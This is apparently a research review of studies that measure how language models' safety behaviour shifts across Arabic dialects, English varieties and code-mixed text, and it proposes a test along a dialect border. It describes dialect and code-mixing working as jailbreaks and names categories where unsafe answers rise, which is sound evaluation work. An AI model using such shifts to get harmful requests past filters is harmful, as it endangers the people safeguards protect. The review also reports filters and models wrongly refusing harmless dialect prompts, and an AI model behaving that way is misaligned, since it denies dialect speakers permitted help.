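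The geographic pattern can even depend on the question format. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) examines whether models know which words people use in each country. Results were more closely related to a country's digital resources when the questions were yes-or-no, and to its vocabulary's distance from Spain's when they were multiple-choice. A tester who used only one format could misjudge which countries need extra tests, and why.

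### Arabic models and distance from the standard

In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied how well language models transfer between standard Arabic (*fuṣḥā*) and the dialects. They used fairly small models that represent text but don't chat, some trained on standard Arabic and others on the Arabic of a single country.

They tested these models by training probes to label parts of speech, find names and judge whether a text is positive or negative. A probe is a very simple classifier that learns a task using only the numbers inside a model, which stays unchanged. If the probe does well, the model must already represent the information needed for the task.

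Standard Arabic has no geographic location, so the researchers assigned it to Yemen to relate the results to geography. They chose Yemen because several studies have found Yemeni or nearby dialects to be close to classical or standard Arabic. On all three tasks, dialect models for countries closer to Yemen tended to do better on standard Arabic text, while those for Algeria and Morocco did poorly.

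They also compared the models' internal representations of the same sentences. If *X* and *Y* are tables of these numbers for two models, with one row per sentence, their similarity is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA (centered kernel alignment) runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the two models represent the sentences more similarly. On this measure, closeness to Yemen mattered mainly for models trained on large amounts of text, and models with little training data showed no such pattern.

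Distance from Yemen and training data are hard to separate. The largest Saudi model was trained on 2.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 100 million for the Moroccan one and 20 million for the larger Algerian one, and Saudi Arabia is also much closer to Yemen. Results from a family of smaller models suggest that data matters at least as much as distance. Oman borders Yemen, but the Omani model did worse on standard Arabic than the Egyptian one, which had about ten times as much training text. The choice of Yemen is debatable, as Khalak and colleagues acknowledge, and another location could change the strength of the pattern.

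Transfer from standard Arabic to dialect matters more for chatbots, because they learn mostly from standard text and then receive messages in dialect. The model trained on standard Arabic often did well at finding names and parts of speech in dialect text, but it was worse at classifying sentiment than many of the dialect models. Khalak and colleagues attribute this to idioms, spelling and forms of negation that standard Arabic lacks. Recognising a veiled threat or a slang term for a drug probably depends on the same kinds of knowledge, so a model could parse a dialect request correctly and still fail to detect that it is harmful.

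## Does safety behaviour change from one dialect to another?

Testers can check this by sending a model the same harmful requests in a standard variety and several dialects, then comparing how often it answers harmfully. Most Arabic safety tests don't allow that comparison because they cover only Modern Standard Arabic, don't record each prompt's dialect, or don't repeat requests across dialects.

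### The same requests in six kinds of Arabic

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, mostly from existing tests. Two AI models and human reviewers checked that the prompts were harmful. Software then translated each one into Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, bringing the total to 49,620 prompts.

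The translations are the weak point of the design. Some of the original prompts came from people writing in their own dialects, but the source collections often didn't label the dialect, so the researchers converted the prompts to standard Arabic. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash then wrote the dialect versions and revised its drafts. It initially refused to translate 157 of the prompts, but repeated attempts and a second model resolved all but two of these refusals. Dropping the refused prompts would have removed some of the most harmful requests from the test.

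Native speakers rated 120 Egyptian translations, giving them an average of 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the harmful intent and 4.59 for sounding authentically Egyptian. Native speakers have not yet checked the other four dialects.

The researchers sent all the prompts to three Arabic-centred models, ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, marked each answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the main results count controversial answers as unsafe. For each variety, the researchers calculated the unsafe-response rate in eleven categories of harm and averaged the eleven rates, so a small category counts as much as a large one. They then defined

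Dialect Shift = average unsafe-response rate in the dialect − average unsafe-response rate in standard Arabic

A positive shift means that the model is less safe in the dialect. The shifts below are in percentage points.

| Model | Rate in standard Arabic | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | −1.3 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | +1.5 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
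| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | +2.6 | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.1 | +3.3 |

The margins of error are between 1 and 2 points, so many of the smaller shifts could be due to chance. Karnak was clearly less safe in all five dialects than in standard Arabic. Fanar was less safe in Saudi and Lebanese, while ALLaM was slightly safer in Saudi and Egyptian. The choice of model mattered much more than the dialect. In standard Arabic, Karnak's rate was 14 points higher than ALLaM's, while no dialect changed any model's rate by more than about 5 points.

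A small increase in unsafe responses can still be large compared with a model's starting rate. Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, had an average unsafe-response rate of 1.3% in standard Arabic, but between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. A developer who tested it only in standard Arabic would underestimate the rate in every dialect by more than half.

Not every dialect has such an effect. Plain translation into Shanghainese or Cantonese barely raised unsafe answers.

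### Large changes in single categories

To find categories that depart from the average, Abdelnasser and colleagues added a second measure:

Category-Specific Dialect Deviation = change in the category's unsafe-response rate − Dialect Shift

The most striking case is ALLaM's unsafe-response rate on requests that involve infringing intellectual property, which rose from 22.9% in standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan. This is a deviation of 16.6 points from its overall Moroccan shift of 0.9 points. The category has only 166 prompts, so the number of unsafe answers rose from 38 to 67. Without this category, ALLaM's overall Moroccan shift would have been about −0.8 points, similar to its shifts in the other dialects.

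The same prompts sometimes had opposite effects on different models, so bad translations alone can't explain the differences. For example, prompts in Egyptian Arabic about weapons of mass destruction lowered ALLaM's unsafe-response rate from 19.5% to 7.4% but raised Karnak's from 42.9% to 50.6%.

The deviation can mislead testers who don't also check the underlying rate. Karnak's unsafe-response rate for intellectual property was about 60% in every dialect and in standard Arabic, but its deviations in this category were all negative, which could look reassuring on their own.

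Comparing responses to matched prompts also shows changes that partly cancel out in the overall rate. On intellectual property, Fanar answered 34 prompts harmfully in Saudi Arabic but not in standard Arabic, and did the reverse on 14. The harmful response rate was 12 percentage points higher in Saudi Arabic, a net difference of 20 prompts, but the verdict changed for 48 of the 166. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time by McNemar's test, which uses only these 48 prompts. The result remained significant after correction for the 165 combinations of model, dialect and category tested.

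However, some verdicts might have changed after any rewording. To separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewording, a test would also need a second wording of each prompt in standard Arabic.

### Prompts by native speakers

In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues had native speakers write 24,051 prompts in standard, Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic, rather than using machine translation. They used most of the prompts to train and test classifiers that label a prompt as safe or unsafe, as a filter might before the prompt reaches a chatbot.

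The best classifier was a version of MARBERTv2, a language model pretrained on about a billion dialectal tweets. After training on 70% of the prompts, it had an F1 score of 0.85 for Moroccan and 0.95 to 0.97 for the other varieties. Moroccan prompts made up a tenth of the test set but accounted for roughly 60 of the 143 errors.

Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that the language model had seen too little Maghrebi text before this training. Algerian is also Maghrebi, though, and it scored 0.95 with fewer than half as many prompts. The reason may be that the harmless prompts were easier to recognise in some varieties than in others:

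| Variety | Harmless prompts | Topics of the harmless prompts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 1,843 | self-harm, harming others, harassment | 0.96 |
| Syrian | 1,535 | the same three, plus adult content | 0.96 |
| Moroccan | 652 | self-harm, harming others, harassment | 0.85 |
| Palestinian | 400 | adult content only | 0.97 |
| Egyptian | 203 | adult content only | 0.96 |
| Algerian | 199 | adult content only | 0.95 |

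Every Algerian and Palestinian prompt about adult content is harmless, and every other prompt in those dialects is harmful. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on them by recognising the dialect and topic, without detecting what makes a request dangerous. In Moroccan, it has to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about the same topics. The same is true in Standard Arabic and Syrian, so they are the fairest comparison, and the classifier still scored 0.11 lower on Moroccan than on either. Its weakness on Moroccan is therefore probably real, but its high Algerian score is poor evidence that it works well in Algeria.

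The researchers also sent 500 harmful prompts to each of seven chat models. The number of unsafe answers ranged from one (0.2%) for Qwen3.6-plus to 23 (4.6%) for GPT-4o-mini. These low rates are reassuring overall, but the sample is too small to show much about any single dialect. If the prompts were divided evenly among the six varieties, each would have about 83, and a model with a true unsafe-response rate of 2% would give only one or two unsafe answers in each.

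### Harmless text that filters block

A model or filter can also fail dialect speakers by refusing harmless requests. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested for this in the safety filters of image generators, which decide whether to allow a written prompt. Their results are not evidence of how chatbots answer.

The researchers started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English. GPT-5.4 translated them into African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. The table shows how often two open-source filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, blocked harmless prompts and how often OpenAI's moderation filter caught harmful ones.

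| Variety of English | Harmless prompts blocked by NSFW-T | Harmless prompts blocked by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

The NSFW-T filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as in standard English, but it blocked harmless prompts in Jamaican English only half as often as in standard English. LatentGuard showed the opposite pattern, blocking Chicano English prompts less often than standard English ones and Jamaican English prompts more often. Testers therefore can't assume that two filters will have the same problems with a dialect.

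A test with only harmful prompts would miss much of this problem because it wouldn't measure how often filters block harmless ones. NSFW-T blocked twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English. On harmful prompts alone, it would appear to protect people better in the dialect, since it caught 88% of them, compared with 72% in standard English. OpenAI's filter blocked almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but let more harmful ones through in most of the dialects.

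To find out whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts. They used CLIP, a model that represents text as a list of numbers, and kept adding typos until the numbers had changed about as much as they did in the dialect version. For Chicano English, the typos lowered NSFW-T's rate of wrongful blocking by 0.1 points, while the dialect raised it by 28.2. The difference suggests that the filter was reacting to particular features of the dialect prompts.

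Those features may partly come from the translator. In one harmless prompt, "unmade bed" became "unmade bed all messed up", and the prompt's NSFW-T score rose from 0.07 to 0.69. The researchers used another model to translate all the dialect prompts back into standard English and found that their meaning and toxicity had changed very little, but no native speakers checked whether the wording was natural.

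OpenAI's filter also caught fewer harmful prompts in two dialects of other languages. The share it caught fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. It didn't block more harmless prompts in either dialect.

More varied training data could help. Kim and colleagues trained their own version of NSFW-T on standard English alone, and the rates at which it wrongly blocked dialect prompts differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filter may have learned to handle GPT-5.4's style rather than the way people really write.

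### Dialect or stated identity?

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) report that writing in dialect can act as a "jailbreak" that nearly eliminates refusals. They gave two models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics and asked for a short completion of each. In some versions, the user wrote in standard English and claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish.

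One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. These are the refusal rates of the other, Gemma 3 12B:

| Instruction | Stated identity | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Black | 28.9% |
| Standard English | white | 20.7% |
| Standard English | Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Standard English | none | 4.5% |
| African American English | none | 5.4% |
| Singlish | none | 0.8% |

Most of the drop comes from removing the stated identity. Without one, Gemma refused slightly more often in African American English than in standard English. Only Singlish had a clearly lower refusal rate. The study used just one instruction in each dialect, so the low rate could be due to the wording of that instruction rather than to Singlish in general.

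The refusals also had little to do with safety. Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 of them, and 97.8% were evasions such as asking the user for the full prompt. The sentence openings weren't harmful requests and were always in standard English. The study therefore supports the claim that stating an identity can make a model less helpful more strongly than the claim that dialect makes it less safe.

### When English is the less safe language

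Developers do much of their safety training in English, so one might expect models to be safest in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, most models did about as well in three other major languages as in English, or slightly worse. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found more exceptions to this expectation. They tested 315 prompts in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million answers in total.

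Twenty-two of the configurations were less safe in English than in languages with little digital text. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Many configurations were the same model with different randomness settings, so the 22 are not independent cases. The gap was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

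Misunderstanding can't explain the gap, since the researchers found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's answers. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again less safe in English, this time including eight that used GPT models.

To separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In their version, the probability of a safe answer is

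*P*(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]))

The terms have these meanings:

- *θ* is the model's general level of safety, and *δ* adjusts it for the language.
- *β* is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- *τ* is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

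Suppose *α* is 1, *θ* is 2, *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.2, and *δ* and *τ* are both 0. The probability of a safe answer is then 79%. If *τ* rises to 1 because a particular prompt causes trouble in Swahili, the probability falls to 57%, even though the model's general safety and the difficulty of Swahili haven't changed.

Some prompts had a high *τ* because of translation errors. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and in another, drugging someone's drink had become stealing it. Native speakers checked 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 106. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in *τ*, but serious errors were unusually common among the most extreme values. Unchecked dialect translations carry the same risk, especially in a category with only 166 prompts.

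The method can also predict whether answers in a language are safe without using any results from that language. When Zhang and colleagues held out one language at a time, the predictions had an AUC of 0.875, which means that a randomly chosen safe answer was rated more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When they held out a random fifth of the results from all the languages, the AUC was 0.94.

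Testers could use such predictions to choose the riskiest prompts for a new dialect. But AUC measures only how well the predictions rank the answers, not whether the predicted rates are right. If every predicted chance of a safe answer were ten points too high, the AUC would be the same. With no data from the new language, the method has to rely on information about the models and prompts, so it can't estimate whether that language makes unsafe answers more common in general, which is what a developer most needs to know about an untested dialect.

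### Can the judge read the dialect?

The rate that a test measures depends partly on the judge model's errors:

measured unsafe-response rate = (true unsafe rate × share of unsafe answers caught) + (true safe rate × share of safe answers wrongly flagged)

Suppose a model answers harmfully 10% of the time in both standard Arabic and a dialect. If the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers in standard Arabic and 60% in the dialect, with no false alarms, the measured rates are 9% and 6%. The Dialect Shift is then −3 points, a larger shift than any in ALLaM's real results.

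Judge models differ widely in how many unsafe answers they catch. Abdelnasser and colleagues had people grade 1,440 answers and compared three judge models with the human grades. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of the unsafe answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% and PolyGuard caught 6.7%. A majority vote of the three caught 28.5%, because the two weaker judges often outvoted Qwen3Guard.

The choice of judge changed the direction of one result. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, Qwen 3.8's overall unsafe-response rate was higher in Moroccan Arabic (3.6%) than in standard Arabic (1.4%). With PolyGuard as the judge, the rate was lower in Moroccan Arabic (0.5%) than in standard Arabic (1.0%).

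Qwen3Guard was probably fairly consistent across the dialects in SalamahBench, because very few of the answers it judged were in dialect. People identified 98.5% of the 1,440 answers as standard Arabic, even though five sixths of the prompts were in dialect. But 13 of the 15 Moroccan answers came from ALLaM, the model with the large Moroccan increase on intellectual property, so human graders should check that result in particular. Models that answer in dialect more often will also need judges that can assess dialect. The human-graded sample has only 240 answers to prompts in each variety, and the main results break down the judges' accuracy by type of harm but not by dialect.

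The judge in ArabicDialectSafety was less reliable. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human grader on 77.7% of 242 answers, but much of that agreement could have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.44 implies that about 60% agreement would be expected by chance. GPT-5.2 also tended to miss unsafe answers, so the seven chat models' true rates of unsafe answers are probably higher than 0.2% to 4.6%.

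Zhang and colleagues found much better agreement between GPT-5.2 and human graders, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. But they had native speakers only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and used Google Translate for the other non-English languages. Translation software can mistranslate a phrase that the judge model also gets wrong, so agreement in those languages is weaker evidence that the grades are right. A dialect test needs native speakers to grade some answers in every variety, including answers that the judge model marked safe.

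### The varieties between the labels

All of these studies compare labelled varieties. SalamahBench includes Syrian and Lebanese, neighbouring dialects so close that many sentences are valid in both. Even so, Fanar's unsafe-response rate on intellectual property was 32.5% in Syrian and 40.4% in Lebanese, a difference of 13 prompts. That could be due to chance, the translator's word choices or a real difference between the dialects. The translator translated the standard Arabic text into each dialect separately, aiming for a single named dialect each time, so the prompts don't deliberately represent people near the border who combine features of both.

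The gap is much wider in North Africa. SalamahBench covers Morocco and Egypt but none of the countries between them. ArabicDialectSafety adds Algerian, but Zaghouani and colleagues list Tunisian and Libyan among the major dialects it leaves out.

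## Can failures lie between two varieties that both pass?

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 3% of harmful requests in Tunis Arabic and 7% in Tripoli Arabic, and its developer's limit is 10%. Both varieties pass. Whether the developer should also test the varieties spoken in the towns in between depends on how the unsafe-response rate changes between the two cities.

If the rate only rises or stays level from Tunis to Tripoli, it must be between 3% and 7% everywhere on the route, so no town along it can have a higher rate than Tripoli. This holds even if the rate jumps at the border instead of rising evenly. It also holds whichever end is worse, so the argument applies to the 22 configurations that Zhang and colleagues found to be less safe in English.

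Comparisons between whole languages give this argument some support. Mustafa and Wu cite S-Eval, a test in which safety scores fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili as digital text became scarcer. In another test, MultiJail, harmful answers were about three times as common in languages with little text as in those with plenty. But Zhang and colleagues found that safety gaps did not grow steadily as text became scarcer. Chinese and Swahili are also not neighbours in a dialect chain, so a trend between them is weak evidence about the dialects spoken between Tunis and Tripoli.

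### How two steady changes can produce a peak

To give a harmful answer, a model usually has to understand the request and then fail to refuse it. A simple formula for this is

unsafe-response rate = understanding × (1 − refusal)

Here, understanding is the share of harmful requests that the model understands, and refusal is the share of those that it refuses. The figures below are invented.

| | Standard variety | Variety in between | Distant dialect |
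|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe-response rate | 1% | 24% | 5% |

With a limit of 10%, both endpoints pass, the standard variety because the model refuses almost everything and the distant dialect because it understands almost nothing. In between, the model understands most requests but refuses fewer of them than in the standard variety.

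Understanding and refusal both fall steadily here, but the unsafe-response rate rises and then falls. The peak doesn't depend on the exact middle values. If understanding and refusal each fell in a straight line between the same endpoints, the unsafe-response rate would still peak at about 14%, just past the halfway point.

The formula assumes that a misunderstood request never gets a harmful answer and that an understood request always gets one unless the model refuses. The example also assumes that refusal weakens while understanding is still high. Changing any one of these values would remove the peak:

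- If the model refused at least 93.75% of the requests it understood in the middle variety, the rate there would be no higher than the distant dialect's 5%.
- If it understood no more than about 17% of requests in the middle variety, the result would be the same.
- If it understood at least 48% of requests in the distant dialect, the rate there would be at least 24%, and a test of the endpoints would reveal the problem.

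The last case matters because models are getting better at dialects, so fewer varieties will pass only because the model misunderstands the requests. If a model understands both neighbours well, unsafe responses can peak between them only if the model refuses less reliably there. This could happen if a developer trained the model to refuse requests in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic but used no examples from the countries between. Suppose the model understood 95% of harmful requests in every variety, and refused 99% of those it understood in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic but 85% in a variety between them. It would then respond unsafely to about 1% of harmful requests in Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic and 14% in the variety between.

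There is good evidence that refusal can weaken before understanding does. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of digital text but only 43.9% in those with little. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity in the first group of languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each new language. A method using this classifier widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two other methods. The models therefore seem to detect harm in many requests they fail to refuse.

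*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, whereas models given Amharic often repeated the prompt or produced corrupted text.

Most tests would count the Amharic answers as safe. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a small Cohere Labs community project, gave the model Tiny Aya Global harmful prompts that mixed English with another language, and counted such answers separately. If answers had been labeled only safe or unsafe, 96% would have counted as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the prompts. About 30% of its answers were confused. In some, for example, it treated the prompt as a translation exercise. If a later version understood those prompts and refused them as often as the others, the unsafe-response rate would rise only from 4% to about 6%, but if it complied with all of them,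 the rate would be 34%.

### Choosing the wrong filter

Some chatbots could also fail because of how they choose a safety filter. If a system detects the language of each message and sends it to a filter for that language, a message that mixes two languages may go to a filter that handles only one of them.

Such messages are common. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) found code-mixing in over 30% of messages in Singaporean chats. The rate was highest, at 36.7%, in very short messages between people in intimate relationships. Short messages also contain little text for a language detector to use, and *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, reports that language identification gets worse on mixed text.

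A study of Bangla makes it possible to estimate the cost of choosing the wrong filter. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, put 10,245 prompts into three forms. One was in Bangla script and another in Latin letters. In the third, software replaced an average of about 40% of the Bangla words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The researchers then trained filters to sort prompts into four levels, from safe to severe. This was the filters' accuracy on each form:

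| Training prompts | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 88.5% | 78.7% | 43.3% |
| Latin letters only | 46.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| All three forms | 88.9% | 89.4% | 85.9% |

A system with only the first two filters would reach 88.5% accuracy in Bangla script and 81.9% in Latin letters if it always chose the right filter. On code-mixed prompts, its accuracy would be at most 78.7%, and it would fall to 57% if the language detector sent half of them to each filter at random. The error rate would therefore be highest on code-mixed prompts, which neither filter was trained on, even though each filter worked well on its own form.

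Kabir and colleagues didn't build such a system, and their mixed prompts aren't a true midpoint between two ways of writing Bangla because they contain words from other languages. The errors also include harmless prompts marked as harmful. Still, the calculation shows that testing each filter on its own form isn't enough. Training on all three forms may be a remedy, since the filter trained that way had no such weakness (last row of the table).

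Another possible remedy is to combine filters instead of choosing one. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) describes ToxGate, which learns when to rely on tools for English toxicity, tools for abuse in Indian languages, or fixed rules. On a different Hindi–English dataset from the one used in training, 88.3% of the messages ToxGate ranked in the riskiest tenth were abusive, a fairly modest gain over the 84.6% for a plain classifier.

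### Words that neither neighbour uses

Transition zones can also contain hybrid words that neither neighbouring dialect has. If a hybrid word refers to a drug or a weapon, a filter that recognises both dialects' words for it might miss the hybrid, while the chatbot might work out the meaning from context. But the chatbot might also misunderstand the word and give a harmless answer.

Bangla has no standard spelling in Latin letters, and unfamiliar spellings have led models both to give harmful answers and to misunderstand requests. Kabir and colleagues describe a request that GPT-4.1 mini refused in Bangla script but answered harmfully in Latin letters. In other cases, models misread the Latin version and answered a different question.

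Hybrid words may be too rare to change a village's average much, so testers should separately report results for requests that contain them. *Code Mixologist* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends breaking down the results of code-mixed tests by how often the language switches, where in the text it switches and which script people use, because overall figures hide systematic failures.

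### What tests of mixed text have found

Finding a peak in failures between two varieties requires testing the same requests in both varieties and at one or more points between them. Studies of code-mixing come closest to this, because researchers can control how much of each language a prompt contains.

Kabir and colleagues sorted their mixed prompts into four bands by the share of words replaced, from under 38% to at least 46%. They asked six language models to judge how harmful each prompt was. In every band, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than for the same prompts in Bangla script, so the amount of mixing made no clear difference. But the bands cover a narrow range, and the study didn't include versions of the prompts entirely in English, Hindi or Urdu.

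On harmful prompts, the six models gave unsafe responses an average of 35.8% of the time in Bangla script, 36.6% when the prompts were code-mixed and 34.0% in Latin letters. Command A+'s rates were 32.0%, 34.9% and 17.8%. It responded appropriately to only 25.2% of merely offensive prompts in Latin letters, compared with 71.0% in Bangla script, so it probably understood little in Latin letters.

Command A+'s results look a little like the invented example, but the rise for mixed prompts is small. Mixing languages and changing the script are also different changes, so the three forms don't lie along one line. In grading, two judge models agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether an answer complied with the request, and a third model had to settle their disagreements.

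*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of mixing. It tested 19 models on seven tasks in English, then in English mixed with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at levels labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. Performance mostly declined as mixing increased, usually dropping most between English and the 25% level. Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy fell from 68.7% in English to 63.4%, 61.9% and 61.2% at the three mixing levels, and Mistral-3B's fell from 37.2% to 24.8%, 22.1% and 19.7%. But two Qwen3 models did better on mixed prompts than in English. Three other models have identical results at every level, which suggests a copying error.

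Most of the tasks, such as arithmetic and word analogies, measure ability rather than safety. The exception is detecting toxic text, on which most models scored below 50%. But the three levels are not properly graded for this task, because the middle set was slightly less mixed than the lowest. On an index of code-mixing, the toxicity prompts averaged 0.85 at the 25% level, 0.81 at 50% and 0.98 at 75%. Das and colleagues also didn't include prompts entirely in the Indian languages.

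Other studies compare only two points. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, found large increases in harmful answers when they mixed other languages into English prompts. On a set of culturally specific prompts, Phi-4B's unsafe-response rate rose from 36.6% to 68.7% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.8% to 84.1%. Without results for the same prompts entirely in the other languages, we can't tell whether the rate rises steadily from English to the other language or peaks somewhere in between.

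*Going PLACES* (2026) has the advantage of using image-generation prompts that people wrote in mixed language themselves. The researchers translated the prompts into English and ran both versions through a filter called ShieldGemma. For 2.13% of the prompts, the filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. It passed more than 90% of prompts in either version, so these cases make up over a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English.

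Mixing can also make a system stricter. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compared English posts with versions that mixed in Tamil. When Tamil was mixed in, a moderation system allowed only 8.6% of the hateful posts it had wrongly allowed in English and sent most of the rest for review. But it also stopped allowing about 35% of the harmless posts it had allowed in English. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with dialect. LatentGuard's detection rate for harmful prompts was 15 percentage points higher in African American English than in standard English. Wrongful refusals, rather than harmful answers, could therefore peak between two varieties.

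| Study | Comparison | Missing endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Bangla and four bands of mixing | the language mixed in | no effect of degree |
| Das and colleagues | English and three levels of mixing | the Indian language | mostly a steady decline, mainly in ability |
| Banerjee and colleagues | English and mixed prompts | the language mixed in | more harmful answers |
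| *Going PLACES* | mixed prompts and English translations | the language mixed in | some harmful prompts pass only when mixed |

None of these studies finds a clear peak in failures between two safer endpoints, but their designs were unlikely to reveal one. *A Two-Way Street* reports that safety degrades as mixing increases, citing work on Urdu in Latin letters. That is consistent with a steady decline, but failures could still peak at a level of mixing that nobody tested.

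### Why code-mixing is only a partial stand-in

People who mix languages switch between two varieties they know, and one of these, the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) measures this mixing by dividing the number of switches by the number of places where a switch could occur. A ten-word sentence has nine such places, so one with three switches scores 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33.

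The same calculation would make little sense for a village between Tunis and Tripoli. Many of its words are used in both cities, so nobody could say which ones count as switches. The villagers may not be switching at all, since they grew up with one dialect. That dialect has its own grammar and may include fudged forms that mixing the neighbouring dialects would not produce.

Evidence from code-mixing could overstate the risk, because English and Hindi differ far more than two neighbouring dialects do. A model that handles Tunisian and Libyan well might also handle a village dialect that shares most of its words with both. But the evidence could also understate the risk, because models learn from huge amounts of English and a fair amount of Hindi, while a transitional dialect may have hardly any text.

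Artificial mixing adds another difference because the software Kabir and colleagues used replaces individual words without following the grammar of real code-mixing. Nobody checked its output by hand. According to *A Two-Way Street*, training on natural mixed text improves models more than training on synthetic text, and common measures of mixing correlate poorly with what people find acceptable. Prompts by local writers would avoid these problems.

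### A test across one border

A better experiment would collect the same requests from people at sites along a line across a dialect border. The transition zones in the Swiss German survey were often less than 30 km wide, so the sites should be about 10 km apart. A 100 km line would then have 11 sites, nine of them between the endpoints.

Researchers should describe each request with pictures or brief notes, because writers who receive a sentence in standard Arabic may copy its wording. At least two people at each site should write every request independently, as they would text a friend. If the model's answers differed as much between two writers from the same village as between villages, dialect would probably not be the cause. Nobody should correct the prompts to make them sound more Tunisian or Libyan.

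The test also needs harmless requests, to measure understanding and to catch wrongful refusals. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) built a filter for six forms of Bangla and found that its main remaining drawback was refusing harmless prompts written in dialect or with irregular spelling.

The researchers would send each prompt to the model several times, since Zhang and colleagues found that answers were less consistent in languages with little digital text. Native speakers who don't know where a prompt came from would mark each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer, a safe answer or a misunderstanding. Running the model with and without its filters would show whether a failure came from the filters or the model.

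The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an unsafe-response rate of 10% from one of 5%, researchers need about 435 harmful requests at each site. If two writers at each of 11 sites each write that many, the total is almost 9,600. This is feasible, given that native speakers wrote 24,051 prompts for ArabicDialectSafety.

Even with 435 requests per site, chance could create an apparent peak. If the true failure rate were 5% everywhere, the highest rate observed among the nine middle sites would still average about 6.6%. The researchers should therefore retest the worst middle site with new requests and count it as a peak only if it is again clearly worse than both ends.

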